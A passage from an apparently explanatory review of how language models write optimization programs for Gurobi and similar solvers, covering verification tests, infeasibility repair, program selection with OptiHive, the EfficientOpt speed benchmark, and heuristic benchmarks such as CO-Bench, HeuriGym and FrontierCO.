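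| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 → 97.4 | 0.5 → 5.8 | 60.1 → 62.6 | 50.0 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 40.4 → 46.3 | 43.0 → 46.0 |
| OptMATH-32B | 2.6 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 56.2 → 31.0 | 34.0 → 34.0 |
| SIRL-32B | 0.0 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 53.2 → 54.2 | 40.0 → 43.0 |

On RetailOpt-190, all of Claude's gain in accuracy came from the longer prompt, which corrected 20 programs and broke four. The behavioural tests did not raise accuracy further at the 0.01% tolerance. On MAMO, the tests corrected 11 of Claude's programs and broke two. Lian and colleagues say the tests did better there because the error is often a single missing constraint, whereas on the retail problems the whole formulation tends to be wrong but still responds plausibly to changed numbers.

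The prompt can also lower performance. It cut the share of DeepSeek's retail programs that returned a solution from 91.1% to 53.2%, because the model wrote mathematics that it then failed to turn into valid code. The model needed the error reports to recover. OptMATH-32B, which was trained to write code directly from the problem, lost 25 points on MAMO. For every model except Claude, the "before" figures on MAMO and IndustryOR come from the paper that introduced SIRL, so differences in set-up may account for part of the changes.

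With ReLoop, Claude's silent failures on RetailOpt-190 rose from 94 to 131. These programs returned a solution, but it was wrong, which is probably worse for a firm than a crash. The number rose because every program now ran but only 16 more were correct.

### False alarms and invisible errors

False alarms like the one at capacity 7 are common. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, rebuilt ReLoop's test and applied it to 326 correct formulations of NL4Opt problems. It flagged 54.9% of them, mostly because it can't distinguish a limit that doesn't affect the best plan from a missing one. They also proved that no threshold solves this, because any threshold above zero flags some correct formulations and a threshold of zero flags nothing.

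Li and Hai's own tests check for behavior that every correct formulation must show. Raising a budget can never make the best plan worse. If a problem has only costs and all its requirements drop to zero, the best plan costs nothing. If two products play the same role, swapping all their numbers leaves the optimum unchanged. A formulation that fails such a test is certainly wrong, provided the testing program has correctly identified the role of each number. These tests flagged none of the 326 correct formulations.

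However, the tests miss many errors. Li and Hai planted single errors in the correct formulations, and the tests found 56.1% of the main types when given a description of the intended constraints. Without that description, which a firm with a new problem would not have, they found none of the 846 omitted constraints, because a constraint missing from the program leaves nothing to test. For example, the program without the exclusion rule passes the capacity test because its value rises from 17 to 20 in the larger bag. ReLoop's test flagged 86.8% of the omissions, but also more than half of the correct formulations.

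Both approaches miss some errors more or less by design. If a program enters one cost in the wrong unit, so that it is always ten times too high, the value still moves in the right direction when that cost changes. Only the swap test can reveal the mistake, and only if another product plays the same role. Constraints that do not affect the plan at any tested setting also go undetected.

Of 5,545 formulations with planted errors, 1,321 (23.8%) still returned the correct optimum. The share was 42% among those with an omitted constraint. These figures help estimate how often a wrong formulation gives the right value, but language models' own mistakes may be distributed differently.

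Lian and colleagues avoid using a language model as a reviewer because it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the program. Li and Hai report more encouraging results with DeepSeek-V4-flash. By majority vote over five responses, it caught 93.2% of the faulty formulations in a mixed sample and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. However, it was not reviewing its own work, so the concern about shared errors remains open.

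A logic solver can replace sampled tests with a proof. *ORSMT* (2026) uses one to search for a plan that the written mathematics allows but the code forbids, or the reverse. If no such plan exists, the mathematics and the code agree, but both may still describe the wrong problem, because a language model that overlooks the exclusion rule will probably leave it out of both. To address this, *Opt-Verifier* (2026) has a language model translate the formulation and its solution back into plain language and compare the translation with the original text.

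### Repairing infeasible models

When a program's constraints contradict each other, Gurobi can compute an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of conflicting constraints in which removing any one allows the rest to be satisfied. ReLoop passes the IIS to the language model. *ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tests how well models use an IIS.

In one example, a plan must make at least 60 units of one product and 50 of another, but total capacity is 100. The IIS contains the two minimums and the capacity limit but does not identify which of the three is wrong. Lowering a minimum, raising the capacity or deleting the limit would each make the problem feasible, and only the problem text shows which change is right.

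Ao and colleagues created 5,362 repair problems by planting errors that made working Gurobi programs infeasible. A model receives the description, the broken code and the IIS, makes a change, and gets a new IIS if a conflict remains. The main score is the share of problems that reach the status OPTIMAL within five repair steps. After training on this task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 95.3% on linear programs, compared with 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MIPs, a version with further training scored 87.1%, compared with 71.0% for Claude. The small model was trained on errors from the same generator, so these results are stronger evidence that solver feedback is useful in training than that the model is good at modelling in general.

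A repaired program can reach OPTIMAL without solving the intended problem, so Ao and colleagues also measure whether the repair preserves the original objective value and what share of the truly conflicting constraints the model identified. The trained model identified 62.4% of them on average, and OpenAI's o4-mini identified 47.8%. When models rewrote a whole program instead of editing it, some of the new programs were feasible but solved a different problem, an error the solver does not report. *ORLoopBench* calls this semantic drift.

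### Scoring each part of a formulation

An evaluator with a reference formulation can check directly for missing constraints. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) score constraints by precision, the share of generated constraints that belong in the formulation, and recall, the share of required constraints that the model generated. They score variables the same way. They also plug 100 random plans into the constraints that appear in both formulations and compare the resulting values, which can reveal a wrong coefficient.

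Their example assigns aircraft to routes, and the reference formulation has four constraints. A language model produced two of them, the limits on available aircraft and the demand requirements, but missed the capacity constraint and the restriction of variables to yes or no. It also added a constraint that variables cannot be negative, so precision was 2/3 and recall was 2/4. The plan still had the optimal value.

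Refai and Ahmed's own results give some reason to doubt their conclusion that recall matters most and precision is secondary. In one aircraft test, DeepSeek Math 7B generated every required constraint and the right variables, but half of its constraints did not belong, and the result was 45% away from the optimum. On the knapsack problem, LLaMA 3.1 lost a third of its precision for adding the correct and harmless constraint that quantities cannot be negative. Precision treats both kinds of extra constraint alike. Because the study matches against a single reference, a correct formulation with different variables can also lose marks, the same problem that led evaluators to abandon NL4Opt's original scoring. The study covers four textbook problems and three models, so its examples are more useful than its ranking.

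### OptiHive and the choice among fifty programs

A firm can also generate many programs and try to choose a good one. *OptiHive* (Bouscary and Amin, 2026) uses a language model to write three things independently: candidate programs that call Gurobi, instances to run them on, and checkers that test the returned solutions. Any of these may be faulty. For example, a checker may omit the same rule as a program, or an instance may have no feasible solution.

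OptiHive first runs every program on every instance and every checker on every solution. Some combinations crash or return unreadable output. To remove these combinations while keeping as many components as possible, OptiHive solves a small MIP with a yes-or-no variable for whether to keep each program, instance and checker. For each failed combination, a constraint requires removing at least one of its three components.

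The remaining results show which solutions each checker accepted, but not which checkers were right. OptiHive estimates this with a latent-class model, a statistical method for inferring hidden categories from unreliable judgements. It starts with rough error rates for the programs and checkers and uses them to estimate how likely each solution is to be valid. It then recalculates the error rates from those estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes from the start that checkers rarely reject a valid solution.

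At capacity 7, the faulty bag program returns items 1 and 3. If eight of ten checkers reject this packing, the model will probably classify it as invalid and the other two checkers as too lenient. If most checkers omitted the exclusion rule, they would accept the packing, and the faulty program would look better than the correct one, with an objective value of 17 against 13. Omitting a constraint never worsens the apparent optimum, so any choice based on objective values depends heavily on the checkers.

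For a problem that minimises cost, OptiHive gives each program the score

g = λ(1 − β)γZ + λβP₁ + [(1 − λ)α + λ(1 − β)(1 − γ)]P₂

and picks the lowest. Here λ is the estimated share of instances that have a feasible solution, and Z is the program's average cost on valid solutions. The program reports a solution to an infeasible instance with probability α and misses a feasible instance with probability β. When it does report a solution to a feasible instance, the solution is valid with probability γ. P₁ is the penalty for finding nothing and P₂ the penalty for an invalid solution. By default, both are ten times the largest objective value that any program reported, so reliability normally counts for more than a small saving.

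Bouscary and Amin tested this on vehicle routing from several depots. In the harder variant, vehicles cannot cross certain line segments. A correct program must compute the shortest detours around these segments before planning routes, but many generated programs just deleted the blocked connections. A program counted as optimal only if all its solutions were feasible and matched a reference solver's objective values. Single programs from OpenAI's o3 were optimal 5% of the time. With 50 programs, 50 instances and 50 checkers, OptiHive picked an optimal program 92.1% of the time. In an easier variant that limits each vehicle's distance, the rate for programs from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 40% to 97%.

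The selection was almost perfect. If 5% of programs are optimal, the chance that 50 random draws include at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having 50 attempts, and OptiHive's contribution is to recognise an optimal one. All 10,000 repetitions of the experiment drew from the same pool of 100 programs, only five of which were optimal, so the evidence is narrower than the number of repetitions suggests. Bouscary and Amin compare OptiHive only with a single program from the same model, not with a simpler method such as choosing the program whose solutions pass the most checks, so it is hard to know how much the statistics add.

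In another test, on switching transmitters on and off to cover moving clients, OptiHive's results depended heavily on the instances and checkers. Only 3% of GPT-4.1-mini's programs were optimal. OptiHive raised the rate to 64.1%, while perfect selection would have reached 78.2%. The rate fell to 19.7% when the weaker GPT-4.1-nano wrote the checkers, and to 23.5% when it wrote the instances, because too many of them were infeasible. On hard problems, generating more programs can make OptiHive's choice worse if many of them share the same mistake and the instances are too few or too similar to expose it.

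## Correct models that are slow to solve: EfficientOpt

Gurobi might solve one correct formulation of a problem in twenty seconds and need an hour for another, which makes the slower one of little use to a firm. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EfficientOpt, a benchmark that measures how often language models write correct but slow programs.

### Big-M constraints

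Two correct formulations differ in solve time mostly because one linear relaxation gives a tighter bound than the other. In the bag problem, the cutting plane tightened the bound enough to make the search unnecessary. A loose relaxation lengthens the search, and big-M constraints often cause one.

A big-M constraint expresses a rule that applies only when some yes-or-no variable is 1. Suppose a machine makes up to 6 units a day, but at most 2 on a day with maintenance. If x is the output and z is 1 for maintenance, the rule is

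x ≤ 2 + M(1 − z).

When z is 1, the last term disappears and the limit is 2. When z is 0, the limit is 2 + M, so M must be at least 4 to allow the full output of 6. Li and colleagues compare M = 8 with M = 4. Both allow the same whole-number solutions, because x can't exceed 6. But in the relaxation z can be 1/2, which makes the limit on x 2 + 4 = 6 when M is 8 and 2 + 2 = 4 when M is 4.

Suppose each unit earns 1 and maintenance is worth 3. The best plan is to skip maintenance and make 6 units, which is worth 6. With M = 4, the relaxation also gives 6, and the solver is finished. With M = 8, the relaxation gives 7.5, because it allows half the maintenance alongside all 6 units, so the solver has to branch. One branch is enough here, but a real plan can have thousands of variables like the maintenance one. Gurobi can usually tighten a constraint this simple before the search starts. It is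 less able to do this when the true limit on x follows from several other constraints together.

Making M too small is worse than making it too large. With M = 2, the machine could never make more than 4 units, and Gurobi would report the wrong plan as OPTIMAL. In a scheduling example from *OptArgus* (2026) with a planning horizon of about 100 time units, an M of a million makes the relaxation nearly useless, while an M of 10 may rule out valid schedules.

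### Keeping a salesman's tour in one piece

The usual formulation of the travelling salesman problem has a yes-or-no variable xᵢⱼ for whether the route goes directly from city i to city j. Its constraints require one arrival and one departure at every city. These constraints alone allow several separate loops instead of a single tour, and formulations differ in how they rule out separate loops.

The textbook version gives each city except the starting one a position uᵢ in the tour. For n cities, it requires

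uᵢ − uⱼ + n·xᵢⱼ ≤ n − 1.

If the tour goes from i to j, then j's position must be at least one higher than i's. This rules out a loop that misses the starting city, because the positions would have to keep rising all the way round. But this is a big-M constraint with M = n, and the relaxation can satisfy it too easily. For example, a relaxed solution can set all six variables between three cities to 1/2. Each city then has one arrival and one departure in total, and giving the three equal positions satisfies every constraint, even though the solution uses no road between them and the rest of the map.

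Li and colleagues contrast this version with one that limits the sum of the variables within every smaller group of cities. The variables among any three cities can add up to at most 2, which rules out the solution above, where they add up to 3. The number of groups roughly doubles with each extra city, so programs for large maps normally add these constraints only when a solution violates them.

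Another expert version sends goods from the starting city, one unit for each of the other cities, and lets them travel only along roads in the tour. A group of cities cut off from the start can't receive its goods, so the model excludes it, even in the relaxation. On one EfficientOpt task, Gurobi took 249.47 seconds with the version that uses positions and 12.97 seconds with the version that uses goods.

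A tighter relaxation doesn't guarantee a faster solve. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some classic techniques for tightening the relaxation now slow solvers down, because they interfere with the solver's own simplifications and cutting planes. The only way to know which formulation is faster is to time the solver on each one.

### 561 tasks with two reference programs

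Li and colleagues compiled OptTips, a collection of 50 cards. Each card describes one modelling technique, when it applies, what inefficiency it removes and how to change the formulation. The example with M = 8 and M = 4 comes from one of these cards. Six language-model agents then used the cards to rework problems from MAMO and OptMATH into tasks where a particular technique applies. At least two human experts reviewed each task. The benchmark has 561 tasks, which cover 29 of the techniques.

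Each task has two reference programs that use identical data. The ordinary program takes a conventional approach, and the expert program applies the technique on the card. The review rules forbid ordinary programs with artificial delays or other handicaps. The language model's prompt contains the problem text and a description of the data fields, but not the reference programs or the technique that applies. The model writes a function that builds a Gurobi model. Its program counts as correct if Gurobi reports OPTIMAL and the value matches the stored answer to within 0.000001.

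This design favours the expert programs, because the agents built each task around the technique its expert program uses. The results therefore apply to problems where a known technique fits, which may not be typical of a firm's problems.

### Results for eleven models

To compare solving times, Li and colleagues add one second to each time, divide the model's time by the reference program's, and take the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks:

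R = exp(average of log[(t_model + 1) / (t_reference + 1)]).

Every task counts equally, and the added second keeps tiny differences between very short runs from mattering. A value below 1 means the language model's programs were faster. The team ran everything three times and reports a typical run.

| Model | Correct (%) | Solving time against ordinary | Solving time against expert | Building and solving against expert | Slowest tenth's share of solving time (%) |
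|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3 | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.43 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.7 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 1.64 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 0.46 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.6 | 0.49 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 72.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.2 | 0.55 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.2 | 0.61 | 1.94 | 1.99 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.5 | 0.50 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 65.8 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 74.0 |
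| MiniMax M2.5 | 56.1 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.8 | 0.66 | 2.03 | 1.83 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.1 | 0.52 | 1.83 | 1.63 | 69.7 |

Every model's programs were faster than the ordinary programs and slower than the expert ones. Gurobi solved all three, so whether a program "beats Gurobi" on speed can depend entirely on who wrote the formulation it is compared with. A comparison with only the ordinary programs would have shown that language models nearly halve the solving time, while a comparison with only the expert programs would have shown that they nearly double it. FrontierOR, a benchmark for generated algorithms, has only one Gurobi reference per task.

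For each of the eleven models, most correct programs took longer to solve than the expert's. Across all models, about two thirds of 4,202 runs were slower. The true gap is probably larger, because a correct formulation that ran out of time counts as a failure and drops out of the time comparison.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the models by speed, because each row covers only the tasks that the model solved correctly. All eleven models solved 47 tasks in common. On those tasks, the expert programs took an average of 43 seconds, compared with 77 for Gemini's programs and 197 for GPT-5.5's.

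Averages like these depend heavily on a few very slow runs. The median solving time was between 23 and 36 seconds, depending on the model, but the slowest tenth of runs took up about 70% of each model's total solving time. In the worst of them, a program by Qwen 3.6 27B took 7,065 seconds on a task that the expert's program solved in 15. Some of the slow runs were on hard tasks, such as Kimi's slowest, which took 4,324 seconds where the expert's program took 2,905. Still, 407 of the 427 runs in the slowest tenths were slower than the expert's.

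A firm can't reliably spot slow programs by their size, because the extra constraints in a larger formulation may tighten the relaxation. In 317 cases, a correct program had both fewer variables and fewer linear constraints than the expert's, but 181 of these programs (57%) were still slower, only slightly below the two thirds for correct programs in general.

Li and colleagues also used a language model to classify the technique in each program. It classified 46.3% of programs as using the intended technique or an equivalent one. It classified none of the 627 programs for tasks designed around decomposition this way. Decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller ones and coordinating their solutions. This result may be partly because the prompt asked for a function that returns one Gurobi model, which leaves little room for a program that solves many. Decomposition also was not always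 necessary, since 93.9% of programs were correct on tasks that split into fully independent parts.

### Two slow programs by GPT-5.5

In the first case, a company has 96,000 production blocks that share a labour budget, and each block can divide its work among ten technologies. GPT-5.5 used one variable for each block and technology, or 960,000 in all. The expert's program instead uses the dual, a second linear program that has the same optimal value under conditions this problem meets. It has one variable λ for the price of labour and one variable uᵢ for the most that block i can earn at that price. If technology k in block i yields a value of vᵢₖ and uses rᵢₖ labour, and the budget is R, the dual is:

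minimise Rλ + Σuᵢ
subject to uᵢ + rᵢₖλ ≥ vᵢₖ for every block and technology, with λ ≥ 0.

A small example shows why the two values agree. Two blocks can each use technology A, which is worth 10 and needs 4 units of labour, or technology B, which is worth 6 and needs 1 unit. The labour budget is 5 units. The best plan runs one block on A and the other on B, for a value of 16. At a labour price of 4/3, either technology earns a block 14/3 after labour costs, and the dual's value is 5 × 4/3 + 2 × 14/3, which is also 16.

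Gurobi took 1,048.04 seconds to solve GPT-5.5's version and 4.44 to solve the expert's, 236 times as long. The dual can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini also modelled the technologies directly, with explicit upper limits on the variables, and its program took 16.18 seconds to build and solve, about the same as the expert's 16.27. GPT-5.5's general approach was therefore workable, and some detail of its program or of how Gurobi handled it must have caused most of the delay.

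The second case is a clearer example of a weak relaxation. A company assigns each department to a city, and the communication cost between two departments depends on both cities. The formulation therefore needs a variable y for each combination, which is 1 if department p is in city i and department q is in city j. GPT-5.5 made these yes-or-no variables and linked them to the assignments x with three constraints:

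y ≤ xₚᵢ, y ≤ x_qj, and y ≥ xₚᵢ + x_qj − 1.

These constraints are correct for whole numbers. But suppose there are two cities and the relaxation puts half of each department in each. The last constraint then requires only y ≥ 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, so all four combinations can be zero, which makes the communication cost zero. The expert's program requires the combinations involving department p in city i to add up to xₚᵢ, and likewise for department q. The four combinations must then add up to 1, so the relaxation includes a communication cost. These equations also let the expert use continuous variables for the combinations, which cuts the number of yes-or-no variables from 5,472 to 288.

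Gurobi took 3,693.24 seconds to solve GPT-5.5's version and 20.75 seconds to solve the expert's, a ratio of 178. Because the expert changed both the constraints and the variable types, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. More broadly, tasks about this kind of tightening accounted for the largest share of the time in every model's slowest runs.

### Build time and solve time

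Before Gurobi can search, the program has to read the data and create every variable and constraint. The runtime Gurobi reports excludes this build time, so benchmarks that use that runtime measure only the solving. The ratios of 236 and 178 are based on it. In the labour case, building the model took most of the expert program's 16.27 seconds. If GPT-5.5's program took about as long to build, the ratio of total times would be roughly 65.

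This can matter a lot. In one shift-scheduling task, Kimi added variables for the running total of staff on duty, while Qwen 3.5 122B wrote out directly which shifts cover each period.

| Program | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.9 | 566.4 | 573.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 547.5 | 2.1 | 549.6 |

Qwen's program was 274 times faster in Gurobi's runtime but 4% faster in total time. Building took longer than solving in 17.3% of all correct runs, and including building time changed whether the language model or the expert was faster in 8.6% of comparisons. About two thirds of those changes favoured the language model, which is why most ratios in the results table are lower when they include building.

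Timing the build and the solve separately can also understate solving time, because some programs solve smaller problems while they build the main one, and Gurobi's time for the final solve can leave out that work. Total time is usually more relevant to a firm, although better code may shorten a long build without changing the formulation.

In 55.6% of correct runs, waiting for the language model to write the program took longer than building and solving the optimization model combined. A firm that reuses the program every morning waits for it to be written only once.

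### Training models to write faster formulations

Training with solver feedback usually rewards only correct answers, as in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026). In *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) added a reward for speed. Their 14-billion-parameter model, SAGE, first chooses a general approach, such as modelling a transport problem as flows along roads, then writes the formulation and the code. During training, a program gets partial credit if it runs and full credit if it returns the correct value. Only correct programs can earn the extra reward for being easy to solve.

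For problems without whole-number variables, the extra reward is 1 − tanh(k/15), where k is the number of steps the solver took. A program that takes 5 steps gets 0.68, one that takes 15 gets 0.24, and one that takes 60 gets less than 0.001. The reward can therefore distinguish good formulations of small problems, but it barely differs between slow and very slow formulations of a large problem. For problems with whole-number variables (MIPs), the reward depends on the remaining MIP gap and the number of branches.

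SAGE averaged 80.3% accuracy on eight collections of word problems, compared with 72.7% for a seven-billion-parameter version of SIRL. A version of SAGE trained without the speed reward averaged 77.4%. Zhao and colleagues also enlarged seven problems up to eightfold and found that SAGE's formulations took less time to solve than those of SIRL and DeepSeek-V3. They did not time the version trained without the speed reward, so the shorter solve times may come from choosing an approach first rather than from the reward.

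The problems were also small, averaging about 200 variables at the largest size. In one example, DeepSeek-V3's program had 424 constraints and SAGE's had 40, but the extra 384 only repeated that variables can't be negative, which Gurobi assumes by default. The difference in solving time was about a hundredth of a second. This is weak evidence that SAGE would avoid the hour-long runs in EfficientOpt.

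### Asking for faster code

A user could also just ask for an efficient program. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* on 100 problems with 4,577 instances. Three language models wrote programs in plain Python, in Python with Google's free solver OR-Tools, and in the modelling language MiniZinc with the same solver. One prompt asked only for a correct program, while the other also suggested ways to make it faster, such as tighter limits on variables and extra constraints.

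The second prompt produced median speed-ups of only 3% to 12%, and many instances became slower. With OR-Tools, GPT-5.3-Codex's share of correct answers rose only from 70.2% to 71.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 43.9% to 36.5%.

Wang and colleagues traced the losses to shortcuts in the code. In plain Python, some programs replaced a complete search with an approximate one. With OR-Tools, some replaced the solver's built-in constraints with big-M versions, which made the search harder. Others limited variables' values without proving the limits were valid. Such a limit is safe only if no optimal solution violates it, as with the M in the machine example. GPT-5.3-Codex's limits were mostly valid, and its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on the problems where it added them, while DeepSeek's were more often guesses, and its accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

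Asking for speed is less risky if a program checks and times every suggestion. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026), Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues started with correct but slow models of eight problems that have constraints but no objective. DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed 100 rewrites in each run. The researchers checked every rewrite's solutions against the original constraints and chose the final version by its solving time on separate instances. If no rewrite was faster, they kept the original. On new instances, 144 of 240 runs gave a faster model, and none of the selected models returned an invalid solution. The average speed-up ranged from 1.55 to 2.26 times, depending on how the search used earlier attempts.

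Even independent attempts without feedback averaged a speed-up of 1.99 times, so much of the benefit seems to come from generating many versions and measuring them. Yuan and colleagues use a similar search for MIPs and report speed-ups of up to 5.5 times. Their search uses Gurobi's statistics as feedback and checks results against known optimal values.

The largest speed-up in the experiments by Michailidis and colleagues was 251 times, from a model that narrowed the search by excluding many valid solutions. That was acceptable because any valid solution would do. In a problem with an objective, the same shortcut could exclude the best solution.

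## Generated heuristics against the best known solutions: CO-Bench, HeuriGym and FrontierCO

The easiest way to judge a generated heuristic, which usually comes without a bound, is to compare its solution with an existing value, such as the best published solution of a public instance or the result of an established algorithm. CO-Bench, HeuriGym and FrontierCO, which first appeared in 2025, take this approach.

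*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems, such as loading containers, landing aircraft and scheduling jobs on machines. Most come from OR-Library, a public archive of operations-research instances dating from 1990. *HeuriGym* (2025), from Cornell, Harvard and Nvidia, has nine less familiar problems, such as building airline crew schedules, designing protein sequences and planning wire paths on a chip. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has eight classic problems, including the travelling salesman problem, with instances from competitions and public libraries. Each of these eight has an easy set, which the best existing methods usually solve to within 1% in an hour, and a hard set, where many optima are unknown. *FrontierCO* tests 16 machine-learning solvers. Most are neural networks trained for one kind of problem, but three are agents in which a language model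 writes a program.

In all three benchmarks, the language model receives a description of the problem and the first lines of a Python function to complete. In most of the experiments, it then receives its program's results on a few development instances and revises the program. The final program runs on test instances that the model did not receive during development. HeuriGym's prompt also states the time limit and the number of processor cores, and it allows only libraries without an optimisation solver. CO-Bench lets programs call free solvers, and by the end of one experiment nine of the 36 programs did so.

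| | CO-Bench | HeuriGym | FrontierCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 36 | 9 | 8 |
| Test instances | 6,482 | 218 | 239 easy, 177 hard |
| Time limit per instance | 10 seconds | 10, 60 or 300 seconds | 1 hour |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Versions an agent may try | 64 | 10 | 64 |
| Compared with | optimal or best known value | value from an expert's program | optimal or best known value |

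### One route, four scores

CO-Bench compares the program's objective value h with the optimal or best known value h*:

s = min(|h|, |h*|) / max(|h|, |h*|).

A score of 1 means that the program's solution matches the best known value. An infeasible solution, a crash or a timeout scores 0. Sun and colleagues average the scores over each problem's instances and then over the 36 problems. They also report a survival rate, the share of instances on which the program comes within 1% of the best known value.

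FrontierCO reports a gap instead:

gap = |h − h*| / max(|h|, |h*|).

An infeasible solution gets a gap of 100%. For a feasible solution, the gap is 1 − s, so the two benchmarks use the same scale in opposite directions.

HeuriGym separates two quantities. The yield is the share of instances with a feasible solution. The quality is the average of min(1, c*/c) over those feasible instances only, where c is the cost of the program's solution and c* that of the expert's. The Quality-Yield Index (QYI) combines them:

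QYI = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield).

Suppose the best known delivery route, which is also the expert's solution, is 100 km long, and a generated program returns a route of 103 km. In the second row of the table, the same program also fails on another instance.

| Program's output | CO-Bench average score | CO-Bench survival rate | HeuriGym QYI | FrontierCO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 km | 0.971 | 0% | 0.985 | 2.9% |
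| 103 km, and an infeasible route on a second instance | 0.485 | 0% | 0.660 | 51.5% |

The 103 km route is almost perfect by HeuriGym's index but does not count towards the survival rate. The survival rate is probably the fairer measure for routing. LKH-3, a specialised program for the travelling salesman problem, had an average gap of 0.03% on FrontierCO's easy instances, so the 103 km route's gap of 3% is about a hundred times as large. 2-opt, an elementary method that improves a tour by replacing two of its roads at a time, had a gap of 20.09% on the same instances. That would still score 0.80 in CO-Bench, so a difference between 0.97 and 0.99 deserves more attention than its size suggests.

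None of the formulas gives extra credit for beating the best known solution. If the program found a route of 97 km, HeuriGym would cap its quality at 1. The other two formulas, as published, would count the improvement as an error, so CO-Bench's score would fall to 0.97 and FrontierCO's gap would rise to 3%. Claims about beating the best known solutions therefore have to be based on the objective values.

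### Twenty-five wins over classical solvers, three over the records

Sun and colleagues first had 15 models each write a program in a single attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.797 for the classical solvers. They then ran nine agent frameworks, all with OpenAI's o3-mini, whose single attempt had scored 0.57. Keeping whichever of 64 independent programs scored best on the development instances raised this to 0.774. Greedy Refinement, which repeatedly prompts the model to improve the best program so far, reached 0.840, and FunSearch, an evolutionary method, reached 0.842. Greedy Refinement beat the classical solvers on 25 of the 36 problems. On three problems, generated programs beat the best known solutions.

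The "classical solver" varies by problem. For each one, the researchers spent about half an hour trying existing solvers, picking the most effective and tuning its settings on the development instances. For example, they chose LKH for the travelling salesman problem, IBM's commercial solver CPLEX for scheduling, and Gurobi for finding the largest set of unconnected points in a network. The first version of the paper, by Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), calls what seems to be the same baseline a "human expert", who had up to 30 minutes per problem and could use search engines and AI. The two baselines' average scores are nearly identical (0.803 and 0.797), and the other published rates match. The 25 wins are therefore best read as wins over what a specialist can set up in half an hour.

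The specialist's choice then had ten seconds on one core. Sun and colleagues set this limit knowing that it rules out proving optimality on most instances, and it especially disadvantages exact solvers. The first version of the paper also scores Gurobi alone, using formulations that o3-mini drafted and the researchers corrected. Gurobi averaged 0.316 and returned valid solutions to every test instance on only nine problems. The score is probably low largely because solutions were missing rather than poor, and it is weak evidence of how Gurobi would do with an hour.

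Failures also affect the 25 wins, because a single zero can outweigh many small differences in quality. A classical solver that found the optimum on nine of ten instances and timed out on the tenth would average 0.90. A generated program that scored 0.95 on all ten would win the problem, despite finding the worse solution nine times. The chosen classical solvers failed on at least one instance in 14 of the 36 problems. Greedy Refinement was no more reliable, since its programs returned valid solutions on every instance in only 20 problems. At least five of its 25 wins therefore came on problems where its own program failed on at least one instance.

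The best known solutions are much harder to beat. Researchers have had decades to improve them, with no ten-second limit, and many are proved optimal, so no program can beat them. That is enough to explain why the wins fall from 25 to three. The survival rate, which is the share of instances where a program comes within 1% of the best known value, gives a better idea of how close the programs came. It was 44.8% for Greedy Refinement and 39.4% for the classical solvers.

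A published record can also be weak because nobody has worked on the instance recently. When Feng and colleagues prepared the hard facility-location instances for FrontierCO, Gurobi beat every published value they found. Beating such a record would be a smaller achievement than beating one that several groups have tried to improve.

### Feasible solutions in HeuriGym

HeuriGym's problems have more complicated rules, and the programs written for them typically run to more than 300 lines. After one round, o4-mini's programs returned feasible solutions for 53.2% of the instances. After ten rounds with feedback, the share was 74.8%, the highest of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall Quality-Yield Index (QYI), at 0.62. No model produced a feasible solution for the chip-wiring problem, although some programs ran and returned output for every instance.

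Feedback helped considerably on the pickup-and-delivery problem, in which vehicles must collect each parcel before delivering it and arrive within set times. Gemini's QYI was 0.42 with five development instances and ten rounds, but 0.24 with a single round.

Two very different programs can both have a QYI of 0.62, so the score doesn't support *HeuriGym*'s interpretation that Gemini's solutions are about 60% as effective as the experts'. A program that matches the expert on 45% of instances and fails on the rest has a quality of 1 and a yield of 0.45, which gives a QYI of 0.62. So does a quality of 0.45 and a yield of 1, which describes a program that always returns a feasible solution but at more than twice the expert's cost. A firm could use the first program with a checker and a fallback for the failures, while the second would waste money every day. CO-Bench's average has the same weakness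 and would give both programs 0.45.

### One hour on FrontierCO

In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues gave every solver an hour per instance instead of ten seconds, and compared three agents using o4-mini with a leading solver for each problem. Gurobi and CPLEX are general commercial solvers, and the other solvers in the table specialise in one kind of problem. The table shows the average percentage gap to the best known solution, with the best of the three agents in each column.

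| Problem | Classical solver | Classical, easy | Best agent, easy | Classical, hard | Best agent, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set of unconnected points | KaMIS | 1.51 | 1.30 | 2.65 | 4.02 |
| Fewest points that neighbour all others | Gurobi | 0.00 | 6.19 | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| Travelling salesman | LKH-3 | 0.03 | 5.65 | 2.89 | 32.00 |
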